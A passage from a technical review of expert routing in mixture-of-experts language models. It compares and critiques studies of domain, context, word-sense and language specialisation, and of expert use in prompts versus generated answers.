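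OLMoE gave the clearest early evidence for domain specialisation. Many of its experts received well over or under 12.5% of the tokens from arXiv, GitHub or books, and one expert in the first layer received nearly all arXiv tokens. General web text was spread much more evenly across experts. Muennighoff and colleagues linked some of these domain preferences to vocabulary by counting which words went to each expert in layer 7, using only each token's top-ranked expert. One expert used heavily for arXiv and GitHub text received units and measurements such as "sq" and "GHz". Another, used heavily for books, received "brother" 91% of the time and "daughter" 78%. They note that domain and vocabulary specialisation are closely linked because domains usually have distinctive word distributions.

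They also found that expert use in later layers is more closely related to the token the model is about to predict than to the one it has just read. The prediction depends on all the preceding text, so this is a form of context dependence that a table of input tokens would not show.

### A standing committee, or the same last token?

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that a small group of experts dominates whatever the subject. They tested OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They grouped the subjects into nine domains and, in each layer, ranked the experts by their average routing weight for each domain. The top $k$ experts for each pair of domains had an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.87 in all three models. In a model that selects eight experts, two domains that share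 seven of their top eight have a similarity of 0.78.

They then kept the experts that ranked in the top $k$ in more than 80% of domains. From these, they selected the ones that no other expert beat on both average rank and steadiness of rank. They call this group a standing committee. It has between one and five members, and in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite it receives 70.5% of the routing weight.

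The study's weakness is that, by default, Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way in every subject, often with "Answer:", and the model's next task is always to produce a letter. If the study's prompts ended this way too, we should expect high overlap between subjects, even from a model that uses highly specialised subject experts earlier in the text.

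Their concentration figures fit this reading. They use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all experts have equal weight and close to 1 when one has nearly all the weight. If a router always selected the same $k$ of $N$ experts with equal weights, the coefficient would be exactly $1 - k/N$.

| Model | Selected | $1 - k/N$ | Reported Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.875 | 0.896 |
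| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.906 | 0.921 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.938 | 0.947 |

The coefficient is highest for Qwen3-30B-A3B almost entirely because the model selects 8 experts from a pool of 128 rather than 64. Wang, Xu and colleagues instead take it as a sign that larger pools strengthen the dominant group. The committee with 70.5% of the weight has four experts, in a model that selects six. If those four were always selected and all six had equal weights, the four would hold 67%.

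A count over whole texts gives a very different result. Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, recorded which experts the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B used for every content token of 1,300 passages. They used entropy to measure how evenly the work was spread. It would be 3 bits if eight experts shared the work equally and 7 bits if all 128 did. In most layers it was between 5.0 and 5.5 bits, as if 32 to 45 experts shared the work equally. The model therefore used its experts unevenly, but a group of five did not come close to dominating.

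Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis on DeepSeek-V2-Lite with web text in ten languages, and again found small committees with large shares. A stricter test is whether the committees for web text and MMLU have the same members. In the 14 layers their tables list for web text, the two committees match exactly in one layer, share a single member in seven, and share none in six. Random groups of these sizes would share about one member in total across the 14 layers, so some experts do recur across very different material, although most committee members do not.

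They looked at individual tokens to find out what the committees do. "Which", "Suppose", "the" and "in" went to the same committee experts across domains, while chemical symbols and financial jargon went to various experts. Vocabulary is a confound here too, but in the opposite direction from the bracket example, because words that every subject uses will give every subject some experts in common.

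In a further test, they blocked one layer's committee at a time in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In the layers they highlight, correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the model gave no answer more than a third of the time. They acknowledge that they did not compare this with blocking other experts that receive similar traffic. In the deepest of these layers, only about 5% of the answers the model did give were correct, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Blocking the committee there must therefore damage more than reasoning or knowledge, perhaps including the way the model produces an answer letter.

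### Hebrew, English and reasoning models

Bar Joseph and colleagues' main question was whether experts prefer a language. They used parallel Hebrew and English texts, mostly from TED talks, so subject matter could not explain a difference. If an expert's average softmax probability is $u$ on the Hebrew texts and $v$ on the English ones, their specificity index for it is

$$\frac{u - v}{u + v}.$$

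They call an expert Hebrew-specific above 0.1, English-specific below −0.1, and shared in between. The threshold is low, since an expert counts as Hebrew-specific if its average probability is just 22% higher in Hebrew than in English. The base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B had 28 Hebrew-specific experts, 44 English-specific and 56 shared. After further training on a mixture of 60% Hebrew and 40% English, it had 22 Hebrew-specific, 19 English-specific and 87 shared. In Nemotron-3-Nano, an NVIDIA model, the same kind of training raised the number of shared experts from 94 to 127 out of 128.

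These totals are flawed because Bar Joseph and colleagues averaged the index across layers by expert number, which combines unrelated networks. A strong Hebrew preference in one layer and a strong English preference in another would cancel out and count as "shared". Their layer-by-layer comparison avoids this problem and shows that the experts used for the two languages differ most in the deepest layers.

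Hebrew and English share almost no vocabulary, so the study cannot show whether experts respond to the language as context or to its tokens. However, further training changed the experts' preferences on the same test texts, so a language's tokens alone do not determine which experts prefer it.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DBES*, compared five models on nine sets of questions, including medicine, law, code and finance. They counted experts over the tokens each model generated in reply. From the share $P_{\ell,i}$ of layer $\ell$'s selections that went to expert $i$, they computed how far a domain's expert use departs from even use, averaged over $L$ layers:

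$$S_{\text{spec}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_{\ell,i}\,\log\big(N P_{\ell,i}\big).$$

With natural logarithms, a model that spread a domain's tokens evenly over half its experts would score 0.69. The score does not compare domains, so a model that used the same small group of experts for every domain would still score well. To compare domains, they used domain isolation, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between one domain's expert use and that of each other domain.

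One version of Qwen3-30B had ordinary instruction tuning, and another was trained for step-by-step reasoning. Specialisation was higher in the reasoning version for eight of the nine sets, at 1.09 compared with 0.90 in medicine and 0.64 compared with 0.44 in one of the two code sets. Wang, Lu and colleagues suggest that complex reasoning requires precise routing to particular experts. But isolation was lower in the reasoning version for seven of the nine sets, at 0.41 compared with 0.54 in that code set. The reasoning version used a narrower group of experts within most domains, and those groups were more alike across domains.

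One possible cause is the text. Reasoning models write long passages of planning and checking that read much the same in law and in finance, and each model in this study routed its own output. Given the same text, the two routers might behave identically. DeepSeek-R1, which is also a reasoning model, scored between 0.10 and 0.31 on specialisation, so training for reasoning does not guarantee a high score.

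### Why the counts disagree

Results from the same model can support opposite conclusions. In OLMoE, one expert takes nearly all arXiv text, which suggests specialisation, but the experts used for different MMLU subjects have an overlap of 0.87, which suggests little. The three studies from 2026 reached three different conclusions about versions of Qwen3-30B.

| Model | Experts per layer | Texts compared | Difference in expert use |
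|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 8 | Sources in the Pile | Very small |
| OpenMoE | 32 | Sources, then languages | Small by source, clear by language |
| OLMoE | 64 | arXiv, GitHub, books, web | Large, except for web text |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | MMLU subjects, last token | Small |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B base | 128 | Hebrew and English, all tokens | Large |
| Qwen3-30B, instruction-tuned | 128 | Generated answers in nine sets | Large |

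The choice of texts explains much of this. Differences tend to be large between texts with different vocabularies, such as two languages or LaTeX and novels, and small between English prose on different subjects. Broad labels can also make a specialised expert look general. *RouterInterp* points out that an expert may serve many fine-grained kinds of input that appear at roughly the same rate in each of the Pile's sources, so its use would look almost even across them.

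The number of experts limits how much specialisation a count can detect. Each expert in Mixtral processes a quarter of all tokens on average, so it must process a wide mixture of text, and its use in any domain can be at most four times that average. In OLMoE the limit is eight times. More experts do not guarantee more specialisation. DeepSeek-R1, which selects from 256 experts per layer, was less specialised on the measures in *DBES* than Qwen3-30B, which has 128.

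Both Xue and colleagues and Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Mixtral's experts look alike because they began as copies of one network from an earlier model, Mistral 7B. This is plausible, but neither group tested it with the number of experts held fixed, and it cannot explain why OpenMoE showed so little domain preference, since Xue and colleagues trained that model from scratch. Starting with different networks does not guarantee that experts will divide text neatly by subject, either. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) describes a model built from networks trained separately on mathematics, code and Wikipedia, plus the general model Llama 2. Its router sent competition-style mathematics mainly to the mathematics expert, but school word problems mainly to the code and general experts.

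The results also vary with layer depth. Jiang and colleagues saw their one exception mostly in the first and last layers, and Bar Joseph and colleagues found the greatest divergence in the deepest layers. Most of the OpenMoE analysis covered a single middle layer, which could miss both effects.

Finally, a researcher can count only the top-ranked expert or all $k$ selected experts. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) reports that in three models for images and text, the top-ranked expert held at most half the routing weight on average. In those models, a top-1 count therefore leaves out at least half the weight on average, while a top-$k$ count includes every selected expert equally, whatever its weight. The cut-off can change the result considerably. When Wang, Xu and colleagues reduced OLMoE's selection from eight experts to six,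 only 39% of the original committee members remained.

### What a count can establish about context

Most differences between domains could come from vocabulary, but very large ones could not. If context had no effect, an expert would take the same share of each vocabulary item everywhere, and its scores in two domains could differ by at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_x \big|p_A(x) - p_B(x)\big|,$$

which is 0 for identical vocabularies and 1 for vocabularies with nothing in common. The OLMoE expert that takes nearly all arXiv tokens must take nearly every "the" and "of" in arXiv papers. If its share of web text is anywhere near the base rate of 12.5%, the gap is close to 0.9, and vocabulary could produce that only if arXiv papers and web pages had hardly any words in common. Context very probably affects this expert's selection, even in the first layer.

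Vocabulary counts give more direct evidence of whether context matters. In layer 7 of OLMoE, the router ranked one expert first for 55% of the occurrences of "Therefore" in web text and other experts first for the rest. The router and the word's embedding were the same each time, so the difference must have come from the word's position or the text before it. Consistent routing is weaker evidence that context doesn't matter, because a token's context may hardly vary. The fragment "icillin" always went to one expert, but it nearly always follows the same few beginnings, such as "pen" and "amox".

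Neither count shows which feature of the context made the difference. The router might send "therefore" to a different expert because the passage is a proof, because the word opens a paragraph, or because the model predicts a comma next. These features occur together in ordinary text, so separating them requires changing one while holding the others fixed.

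## Experiments that change the context or the word and hold the other fixed

A researcher can test whether context affects routing by keeping a word and changing the text before it. Keeping the text and changing the word shows how much the word itself contributes. A third experiment compares a text with its translation, which keeps the meaning but replaces nearly all the tokens. In these experiments, changing the context usually changes some of the selected experts, but how many depends on the layer and on what else changes with the context.

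### One word in two senses

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, tested six models on 1,000 sentence pairs from the public Words-in-Context dataset. The sentences in each pair share a word, and a label records whether it has the same sense in both. For example, "carry" has different senses when people carry camping gear and when sound carries over water.

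In "sound carries well over water", the words after "carries" come too late to affect which experts process it. Olson and colleagues therefore asked the model to define the word in its context, and supplied the start of the reply, "Sure! Here is the definition of the word", followed by the word itself. By that last mention, the model has processed the whole sentence. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, they instead supplied the start of a train of thought about the word's meaning. They then counted the experts that both sentences in a pair used at each layer. They do not specify which token's routing they recorded, but the prompt suggests that it was the last mention of the word.

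Raw counts are hard to compare between models. Sharing one expert means little in Mixtral, which selects two of eight, and more in DeepSeek-R1, which selects 8 of 256. Olson and colleagues therefore corrected for chance. Suppose a layer selects $k$ of its $N$ experts at random for each of two tokens. Each of the second token's experts has a probability of $k/N$ of being among the first token's, so the expected number in common is $k \times k/N = k^2/N$. If the two tokens actually share $o$ experts, the corrected score is

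$$\text{score} = \frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}.$$

The numerator is the overlap beyond chance, and the denominator is the largest value that excess could take. Identical sets score 1, and sets with only the overlap expected by chance score 0. If two tokens share five of their eight experts in DeepSeek-R1, the expected overlap is 64/256 = 0.25 and the score is 4.75/7.75 = 0.61. If they share one of their two experts in Mixtral, the expected overlap is 4/8 = 0.5 and the score is 0.5/1.5 = 0.33. The uncorrected proportions, 63% and 50%, differ by much less.

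| Model | Selected per token | Shared by chance | Drop in score for each expert not shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 of 256 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Mixtral 8x7B and 8x22B | 2 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 of 16 | 0.06 | 1.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 of 128 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

In all six models, pairs with the same sense had a higher average score across layers than pairs with different senses (p < 0.001). The difference was generally largest in the middle layers, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. The two Llama models gave noisier results, as expected, because each layer selects only one routed expert, so a pair either matches or does not.

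Olson and colleagues also report that the difference grows with model size, except that Llama 4 Scout shows a strong effect for a fairly small model. Six models are too few to establish this trend. DeepSeek-R1 is the largest, but it also has the most experts and was the only one given the reasoning prompt, and any of these could explain its result.

### The sentence matters more than the sense

Changing a word's sense has a small effect on expert overlap. None of the average differences is much above 0.06. The scores range roughly from 0.4 to 0.8 in the DeepSeek models, depending on the layer, and are mostly above 0.7 in Mixtral. If same-sense pairs scored 0.60, different-sense pairs would score about 0.54, so nine-tenths of the overlap would remain. In DeepSeek-R1, a difference of 0.06 is less than half of one expert out of eight. In Mixtral, it would mean that about one extra pair in 11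 differs by one expert. The low p-values are compatible with a small effect, because a test on 1,000 pairs can detect a small average difference.

The same-sense pairs show a larger effect that the paper does not discuss. In these pairs, the word, its sense and the wording of the request stay the same, and only the example sentence changes. If word sense were the only part of the context that affected routing, the scores would be close to 1. DeepSeek-R1 scores 0.60, which means that changing the sentence replaces about three of the eight experts the model selects. Changing the sense as well replaces at most another half an expert. Context therefore seems to affect routing substantially, with word sense accounting for only a small part of the effect.

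Some of those three replacements may not be due to the content of the sentence. The word's position differs between prompts, and the paper's illustration pairs "carry" with "carries", which are different tokens. If the prompts repeated the form used in each sentence, some same-word pairs contained different forms of the word. That would lower the overlap for both kinds of pair, but it would bias the difference between them only if mismatched forms were more common in one kind.

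The definition prompt could make the effect of sense look larger or smaller than it is in ordinary text. It directs the model to the word's meaning just before the model has to state it, and different senses need different definitions. Muennighoff and colleagues found that expert use in OLMoE's later layers is closely related to the next token, so some of the difference between senses may reflect the coming definition. But the words immediately before the last mention are the same in every prompt, which should make the hidden states more alike. Repeating the test on ordinary passages, with all the relevant context before the word, would show which influence is stronger.

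The chance baseline is another difficulty, because it assumes that the router uses all experts equally often. If a layer like those in DeepSeek-R1 always selected the same two experts and chose the other six at random, two unrelated tokens would share 2.14 experts on average and score 0.24 instead of 0. The scores may therefore overstate how much of the overlap is due to the word. A better baseline would be the overlap between unrelated words in the same prompt. The comparison between same-sense and different-sense pairs is safer, because the same chance term is subtracted from both.

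A word's sense and its topic usually change together, which is the hardest problem for these experiments. A sentence about camping gear differs from one about sound in vocabulary, subject and grammar, as well as in the sense of "carry". If same-sense pairs tend to be closer in topic, topic alone could explain the difference in routing. To separate the two, a researcher could compare "bank" in two sentences of a flood report, one about a river bank and one about a bank with water in its vault, so that the sense changes within one topic. The researcher could then compare the flooded bank with a bank robbery in a film review, which changes the topic but keeps the financial sense. Olson and colleagues did not sort their pairs this way, so their results show that routing responds to something associated with sense, which may not be sense itself.

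### One sentence with a different word

For the reverse experiment, Olson and colleagues used SWORDS, a dataset of word substitutions rated by people for how well they preserve a sentence's meaning. They built sets of three sentences that differ only in one word. In one set, a character calls her last show "glorious" in the original sentence, "splendid" in the equivalent one and "notable" in the one with a different meaning. They used the same kind of definition prompt and compared the experts for each substitute with those for the original word. In all six models, equivalent words shared more experts with the original than different words did, with p-values below 0.0001.

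This result is evidence that routing reflects similarities between words. In the hash-routed layers of *DeepSeek-V4*, by contrast, "splendid" should be no more likely than "notable" to share experts with "glorious". But the result does not show that context affects routing. "Glorious" and "splendid" probably have similar embeddings before the model processes any context, so a linear router that responded only to token identity could send them to similar experts.

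Olson and colleagues also looked for experts that handle particular kinds of reasoning. They collected about 200,000 tokens from DeepSeek-R1 as it worked through a simulated science task, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states entering the layer 7 router. One feature was active on "hypothesis", "analyzing", "definitely" and "scientific", and all four words had the same five most-used experts. They conclude that experts also specialise by thought process.

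The paper's tables also list three of those five experts among the top five for "formatted", "559" and "854", which have no obvious connection to forming hypotheses. This is a reason for doubt, because the router may simply choose these experts often. The method also favours agreement between the autoencoder's groups and the router's choices, because both are based on the same hidden states.

### "Apple" in code and "bank" by the river

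Wang and colleagues placed the word "apple" in an everyday text and in a coding text and recorded which experts gpt-oss-20b selected for it. The model selects 4 of 32 experts in each layer. The two sets overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. The researchers found a similar result when they placed a six-token sentence in an everyday context and a medical one and counted how often the model used each expert over the six tokens.

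The sentence is the better test of distant context because, from its second token onwards, each token follows the same word in both texts, so some of the difference must come from further back. The paper plots these results but gives no overlap scores, so the size of the decline is uncertain. It also has no control in which "apple" appears in two everyday texts. Olson and colleagues' same-sense pairs suggest that changing the sentence alone would replace some experts, so the decline may not be specific to code or medicine.

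These results conflict with the "context-independent specialisation" that Xue and colleagues reported in *OpenMoE*. Wang and colleagues believe that OpenMoE was trained too little for its routing to become sensitive to context, but they did not test this. A direct test would run the same words in the same contexts through saved versions of one model and check whether the overlap falls as training continues. Xue and colleagues found stable routes across their own saved versions, which gives Wang and colleagues' explanation little support. The conflict may also be smaller than it looks, since context could still affect which of its few experts each token used in OpenMoE.

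*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* compares the experts selected for "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank", and reports overlaps of 14.3%, 14.3% and 33.3% at three routing steps. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude from this that routing is semantic and not positional. Their model is very small, with about 80 million parameters, and they trained it only on Wikipedia text. Each layer has 1,024 experts, and at each step the router selects four by the angle between the token's vector and a learned vector for each expert. The router then repeats the selection with the updated token, so the three steps take place within one layer, which they do not specify.

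"Bank" is the third word in both phrases, so word position cannot explain the low overlap. But the preceding words also differ, and that could explain it. Testing this requires a second river phrase, such as "steep grassy bank". If that also shared only one expert in four with "muddy river bank", the low overlap would not be due to the word's sense.

The overlap is also not low for a layer with 1,024 experts. On Olson and colleagues' scale, the three steps score 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. Ternovtsii and Bilak describe the routes as 86% different, but that figure fits only the first two steps.

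The number is also hard to apply to larger models because these experts are simple. Each one responds to a single direction in the hidden state and adds a multiple of a single output vector. Many appear to do related work; for example, the researchers found a group of 36 experts that all promote small whole numbers. When a token switches between two such experts, the Jaccard overlap falls even though the computation may hardly change. So the "bank" comparison shows that the choice of experts can depend on the preceding words, but not how strong the dependence usually is or whether the word's sense causes it.

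An experiment on the same model gives better evidence about which properties of a word affect routing. Ternovtsii and Bilak compared 15 pairs of words with similar frequencies, each made up of a grammatical word, such as "were" or "both", and a content word, such as a noun. At every layer, routing separated the two classes and followed grammatical class more closely than frequency, by a margin that grew with depth. A word's grammatical role therefore seems to affect routing, which helps explain why early studies found so many syntactic patterns in their routing records.

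Larger samples support the general conclusion that one token can take several routes. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026), for example, traced 500 colons through Qwen3-30B-A3B and found that they passed through different sequences of experts in Python type annotations, before lists or explanations, and in times of day.

### The same text in another language

If routing depended on meaning alone, a sentence and its translation would use the same experts. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, using parallel texts from FLORES-200, a translation dataset. They compared routing for English with routing for 12 other languages, from French and Chinese to Assamese and Bambara, in Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE.

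Words in a translation rarely line up one to one, so they compared whole texts. For each text and layer, they averaged the router's softmax probabilities over all tokens to get a distribution $q$ over the $N$ experts. If $q'$ is the distribution for the translation, $m$ is the average of $q$ and $q'$, $H$ is entropy, and $\bar H$ is the average of $H(q)$ and $H(q')$, their measure of divergence is equivalent to

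$$D = \frac{H(m) - \bar H}{\log N - \bar H}.$$

If both texts activate the same experts to the same degree, averaging their distributions over experts changes nothing, and $D$ is 0. If they activate different experts, averaging makes the distribution more even, which raises its entropy, and $D$ approaches 1.

For most of the languages and models, divergence from English was high in the first layers, low in the middle and high again at the end. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In OLMoE, a model trained mainly on English, it appeared for French and Chinese but not for most of the other languages. In Phi-3.5-MoE it appeared only after the first two layers, and the first layer used the same few experts for every language.

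The simplest explanation is that early layers respond to the tokens, which differ between languages, while middle layers respond to a representation that the languages share. The last layers have to produce words in a particular language, so routing differs between languages again. *Towards Democratizing LLMs* found a different pattern in versions of OLMoE with further multilingual training, where early layers were general and later ones specialised by language. Both studies, along with Bar Joseph and colleagues' comparison of Hebrew and English, found language specialisation in the late layers.

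High divergence in the early layers may partly reflect the formula. Bandarkar and colleagues introduced the correction because router probabilities become more concentrated with depth, which would otherwise dominate the comparison. But the correction also makes small differences count for more in the early layers, where the probabilities are most even. For example, if a layer had two experts, and English used them 51% and 49% of the time while French used them 49% and 51%, the average would be perfectly even and $D$ would be 1, the same as if the two languages had no expert in common.

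Low divergence between languages in the middle layers is also hard to interpret, because the routing of an English sentence might resemble that of any French sentence there, even one about something else. Comparing English sentences with translations of different sentences would settle this. General-purpose experts are unlikely to explain the whole effect, however. When Bandarkar and colleagues compared English medical and mathematical texts with general English text, routing differed most in the middle layers, though these differences were smaller than those between languages. The middle layers therefore distinguish subjects more than other layers do, although they distinguish languages less.

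The better a model understood a language, the more its routing for that language resembled its routing for English. In OLMoE's middle layers, the correlation between divergence from English routing and accuracy on a reading test based on the same passages was between −0.80 and −0.95. In gpt-oss-20b it was weaker, between −0.40 and −0.60. For Bambara, which the models barely understood, divergence stayed high throughout. Poor routing could cause poor understanding, but a model that fails to understand a text will also produce unusual hidden states, and these alone would change the routing.

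### Steering other languages towards the experts used for English

To test for a causal effect, Bandarkar and colleagues changed the routing. They found experts that each model selected much more often for English mathematics problems than for general English text, typically for an additional 30% of tokens or more. Then, while the model solved problems in other languages, they raised the router scores of these experts in the middle layers by half the standard deviation of all the scores. In some cases, they forced the router to select these experts. They changed very few experts, such as 22 in all of Qwen3-30B-A3B for mathematics. They repeated the procedure with medical questions.

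| Model | Mathematics, before and after | Medicine, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4%, 78.0% | 68.2%, 69.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5%, 58.9% | 57.8%, 58.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.9%, 71.5% | 63.8%, 64.5% |

These are average accuracies over 10 languages other than English for mathematics and 13 for medicine. The mathematics test, MGSM, has 250 school problems in each language. The paper's opening figure shows a larger gain for Bengali, from 77.6% to 82.4%, which would be 12 more correct answers. Its results table for Qwen3-30B-A3B starts from the same 77.6% but ends at 79.6%, which would be only five more. Not every language improved, and accuracy in Thai fell by 4.4 points in the same model.

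Bandarkar and colleagues report that the overall gains are statistically significant across languages, but they chose the threshold and strength of the change separately for each model, so some of the improvement may come from that search. More persuasive evidence is that steering outside the middle layers quickly made results worse, and that English mathematics scores fell by 0.4 to 2.4 points. If these experts helped with any mathematics problem, English should have improved too. This fits the paper's explanation that the models underuse some relevant experts in other languages. It does not show that the experts do exactly the same work in Bengali as in English, because higher accuracy requires only that their output be useful in both.

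### How much follows the word at each depth

Hayashi and colleagues' measurements of generated C programs allow a rough comparison between word and context. Like DeepSeek-R1, their model selects 8 of 256 experts, so their Jaccard averages convert approximately to Olson and colleagues' scale. In the first layer, where the word matters most, the same token in two different programs scores about 0.82, and different tokens at matching positions score about 0.16.

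The gap narrows in the middle layers, where the same token scores about 0.60 (layer 20) and different tokens score about 0.34 (layer 14). The word is still the best single predictor of which experts are selected, but it does not determine about three of the eight. The score of 0.60 is within the range that Olson and colleagues found for the DeepSeek models, although the texts were very different. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), a study of neurons inside experts, likewise found that most of the difference between domains remained when it compared only token types that the domains share.

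The influence of context does not grow steadily with depth. Bandarkar and colleagues found that, in the last layers, randomly chosen tokens from the same text shared far more experts when the text was in a language other than English. The language of the text, which is part of the context, therefore has a strong influence in those layers, and individual words have less. Yet Wang and colleagues found that unrelated prompts used nearly identical experts in the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, so a change of subject can have almost no effect at that depth.

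All these estimates count each selected expert equally, which probably exaggerates the effect of context on what the layer computes. Wang and colleagues' test with simplified hidden states changed the lower-ranked experts far more often than the top one. If changing the context also mainly affects the lower ranks, the three experts that a new sentence replaces would carry less than three-eighths of the routing weight. None of the experiments that changed a word's context measured the overlap by routing weight.

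## Expert use in the prompt and in the generated answer

A model first reads the prompt, whose tokens pass through each layer together (prefill), and then writes the answer one token at a time (decode). Each token it writes goes back in as input and becomes context for the rest of the answer. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so two runs on the same prompt can produce different answers, and after the first difference the router processes tokens in different contexts.

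The router applies the same rule to the prompt and to the generated answer. If a user pasted an answer back in after the same prompt, in the same format, its tokens would go to the same experts as when the model generated them, apart from rounding errors. Any difference in expert use between prompts and answers must therefore come from the text. This matters for studies that measure expert use only in the prompt, such as the MMLU study by Wang, Xu and colleagues.

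### How well the prompt predicts the answer's experts

Wang and colleagues gave Ling-mini, an instruction-tuned model, three pairs of prompts. One pair asked about different concepts in the same style, one asked about the same concept in plain and in mathematical language, and one asked for solutions to competition problems in different languages. Expert use on the two prompts in each pair was almost identical. As the answers grew longer, expert use stayed similar in some pairs and diverged sharply in others. They conclude that expert use in the prompt is not a reliable guide to expert use in the answer.

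The prompts may have looked alike only because they shared most of their words. Asking for an answer in French instead of English changes one word of the prompt and nearly every word of the answer. A reader could predict from the two prompts that the answers would differ, but an average over all the prompt tokens hides the effect of that one word.

A much larger sample suggests the opposite. Choi, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *ELDR*, wanted to group requests that would need the same experts, so that each machine would have fewer expert weights to load. They had to group the requests before the model began its answers. They tested three models on two collections of requests, one from benchmarks in code, mathematics, medicine and law, and one from multilingual chats. For each of 1,000 requests per model and collection, they correlated expert use in the prompt with expert use in the answer.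 The correlation averaged 0.69, compared with 0.18 when they paired a prompt with the answer to a different request. Pairs of requests with similar expert use in their prompts also tended to have similar expert use in their answers, with a rank correlation of about 0.75.

These results are compatible. Requests drawn at random differ in subject or language, which affects expert use in both the prompt and the answer, whereas Wang and colleagues chose nearly identical prompts. A prompt's routing can therefore help predict that the answer will use the experts typical of Russian or of law, but not how expert use will differ between the answers to two similar requests. The length of the answer may also matter, because Choi and colleagues capped answers at 512 tokens in their serving tests, and a long chain of reasoning could move further from the prompt.

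Predicting the total use of each expert over an answer is also easier than predicting the experts for the next token. *MELINOE* (2026), a paper on running these models with little memory, reports that predictors of expert use often help only slightly, because routing is so noisy that the system discards loaded experts before it can reuse them.

A high similarity between expert use in the prompt and in the answer means little without a comparison like the one with mismatched requests. *DAOP* (Zhang, Aggarwal and Mitra, 2025) reports a cosine similarity of about 91% in Mixtral 8x7B but gives no such comparison. Cosine similarity can be that high even when the prompt and the answer favour opposite experts. If four of Mixtral's eight experts each took 15% of the work in the prompt and the other four took 10% each, and these shares were reversed in the answer, the similarity would be 92%.

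### An exam question and the history of Wimbledon

In their late layers, some models can use the same experts even for unrelated prompts. Wang and colleagues compared two inputs to gpt-oss-20b, a 411-token question from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam and a 2,500-token Wikipedia passage on the history of Wimbledon. In the deeper layers, the model used nearly the same experts for both. As it wrote its answer to the exam question, its expert use diverged from its expert use for the Wimbledon passage, and did so sooner in the later layers.

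They then tested whether the experts that the prompts left idle mattered. They ran one hand-written paragraph through the model, kept the 12 most-used of the 32 experts in each of the last few layers, and removed the rest. They measured the effect by the model's loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each actual next token. Removing experts from the last two layers raised the loss on prompts by less than 10% for all four topics they tried. A 10% rise from 2.0 to 2.2, for example, lowers the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 11.1%. When the text included an answer, the loss rose substantially more, whether gpt-oss-20b or another model had written that answer.

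This is stronger evidence than a routing count, because it shows that removing the experts affects predictions. But the comparison may exaggerate the contrast between prompts and answers. A model usually predicts a fluent answer more easily than a user's question, so its loss on the answer starts lower. The same rise of 0.2 would be 7% of a loss of 3.0 but 40% of a loss of 0.5. The 12 experts were also chosen using a paragraph that the model read as a prompt, which favours prompts. Choosing 12 experts using an answer instead, and testing them on prompts, would show how much this matters.

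Wang and colleagues suggest that the late layers prepare the coming output, and that gpt-oss-20b always starts its output the same way. In their two examples, a request for a summary and an exam question, the reply opens with the same formatting markers and the word "analysis", followed by "We need to". If the late hidden states represent this opening, they should be similar for any prompt, and so should the experts selected in those layers. Muennighoff and colleagues found that late routing in OLMoE is more closely related to the next token than to the current one, which supports the idea that late layers prepare the coming output.

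The explanation works best for the last token of the prompt, whose hidden state produces the first token of the reply. But the expert counts cover every prompt token, including words in the middle of the Wimbledon passage, long before the reply. Those earlier tokens may converge because the final stages of training usually reward a model only for its replies, so little keeps the hidden states of prompt tokens distinct in the late layers. Nobody has tested this for gpt-oss-20b.

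The chat template, the fixed formatting that marks out the user's message and the reply, seems to contribute to the convergence, which was weaker in gpt-oss-20b without it. ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, an instruction-tuned model that does not produce long reasoning, showed no comparable convergence. Wang and colleagues induced convergence in such models by repeating the input up to 12 times, which strengthened the direction that all the hidden states share. Expert use then became almost as similar across unrelated texts as across texts from one domain.

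The paper's abstract describes the effect as strongest "in reasoning models", but only gpt-oss-20b with its chat template showed the effect without repeated input. *DBES* found that a reasoning model's expert use was more alike across domains, but it measured this in generated answers, where gpt-oss-20b's expert use diverged. That finding therefore does not support the abstract's claim about reasoning models in general.

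### Thirty problems and sixty authors

If experts specialised in mathematical content, two solutions to the same problem should use similar experts, whoever wrote them. Wang and colleagues tested this with 30 problems from the February 2025 round of HMMT, a student mathematics competition. They took solutions that 60 models had written, with four attempts at each problem, and ran the texts through three mixture-of-experts models. They compared experts only within the same mixture-of-experts model, because expert numbers don't correspond across models.

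At each layer, Wang and colleagues measured the Jaccard similarity between the sets of experts that accounted for 80% of each solution's expert use. Solutions to the same problem by different authors overlapped by about 60%, and solutions to different problems by the same author overlapped about as much. Two attempts by the same author at the same problem overlapped much more. They found this pattern in every layer and in all three models, and conclude that changing the author affects expert use as much as changing the problem.

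An overlap of 60% may be high or low, depending on how many experts the sets contain. If each set contains a share $q$ of the layer's experts, chosen at random, the two sets have about $q^2$ of the experts in common and $2q - q^2$ in total, so

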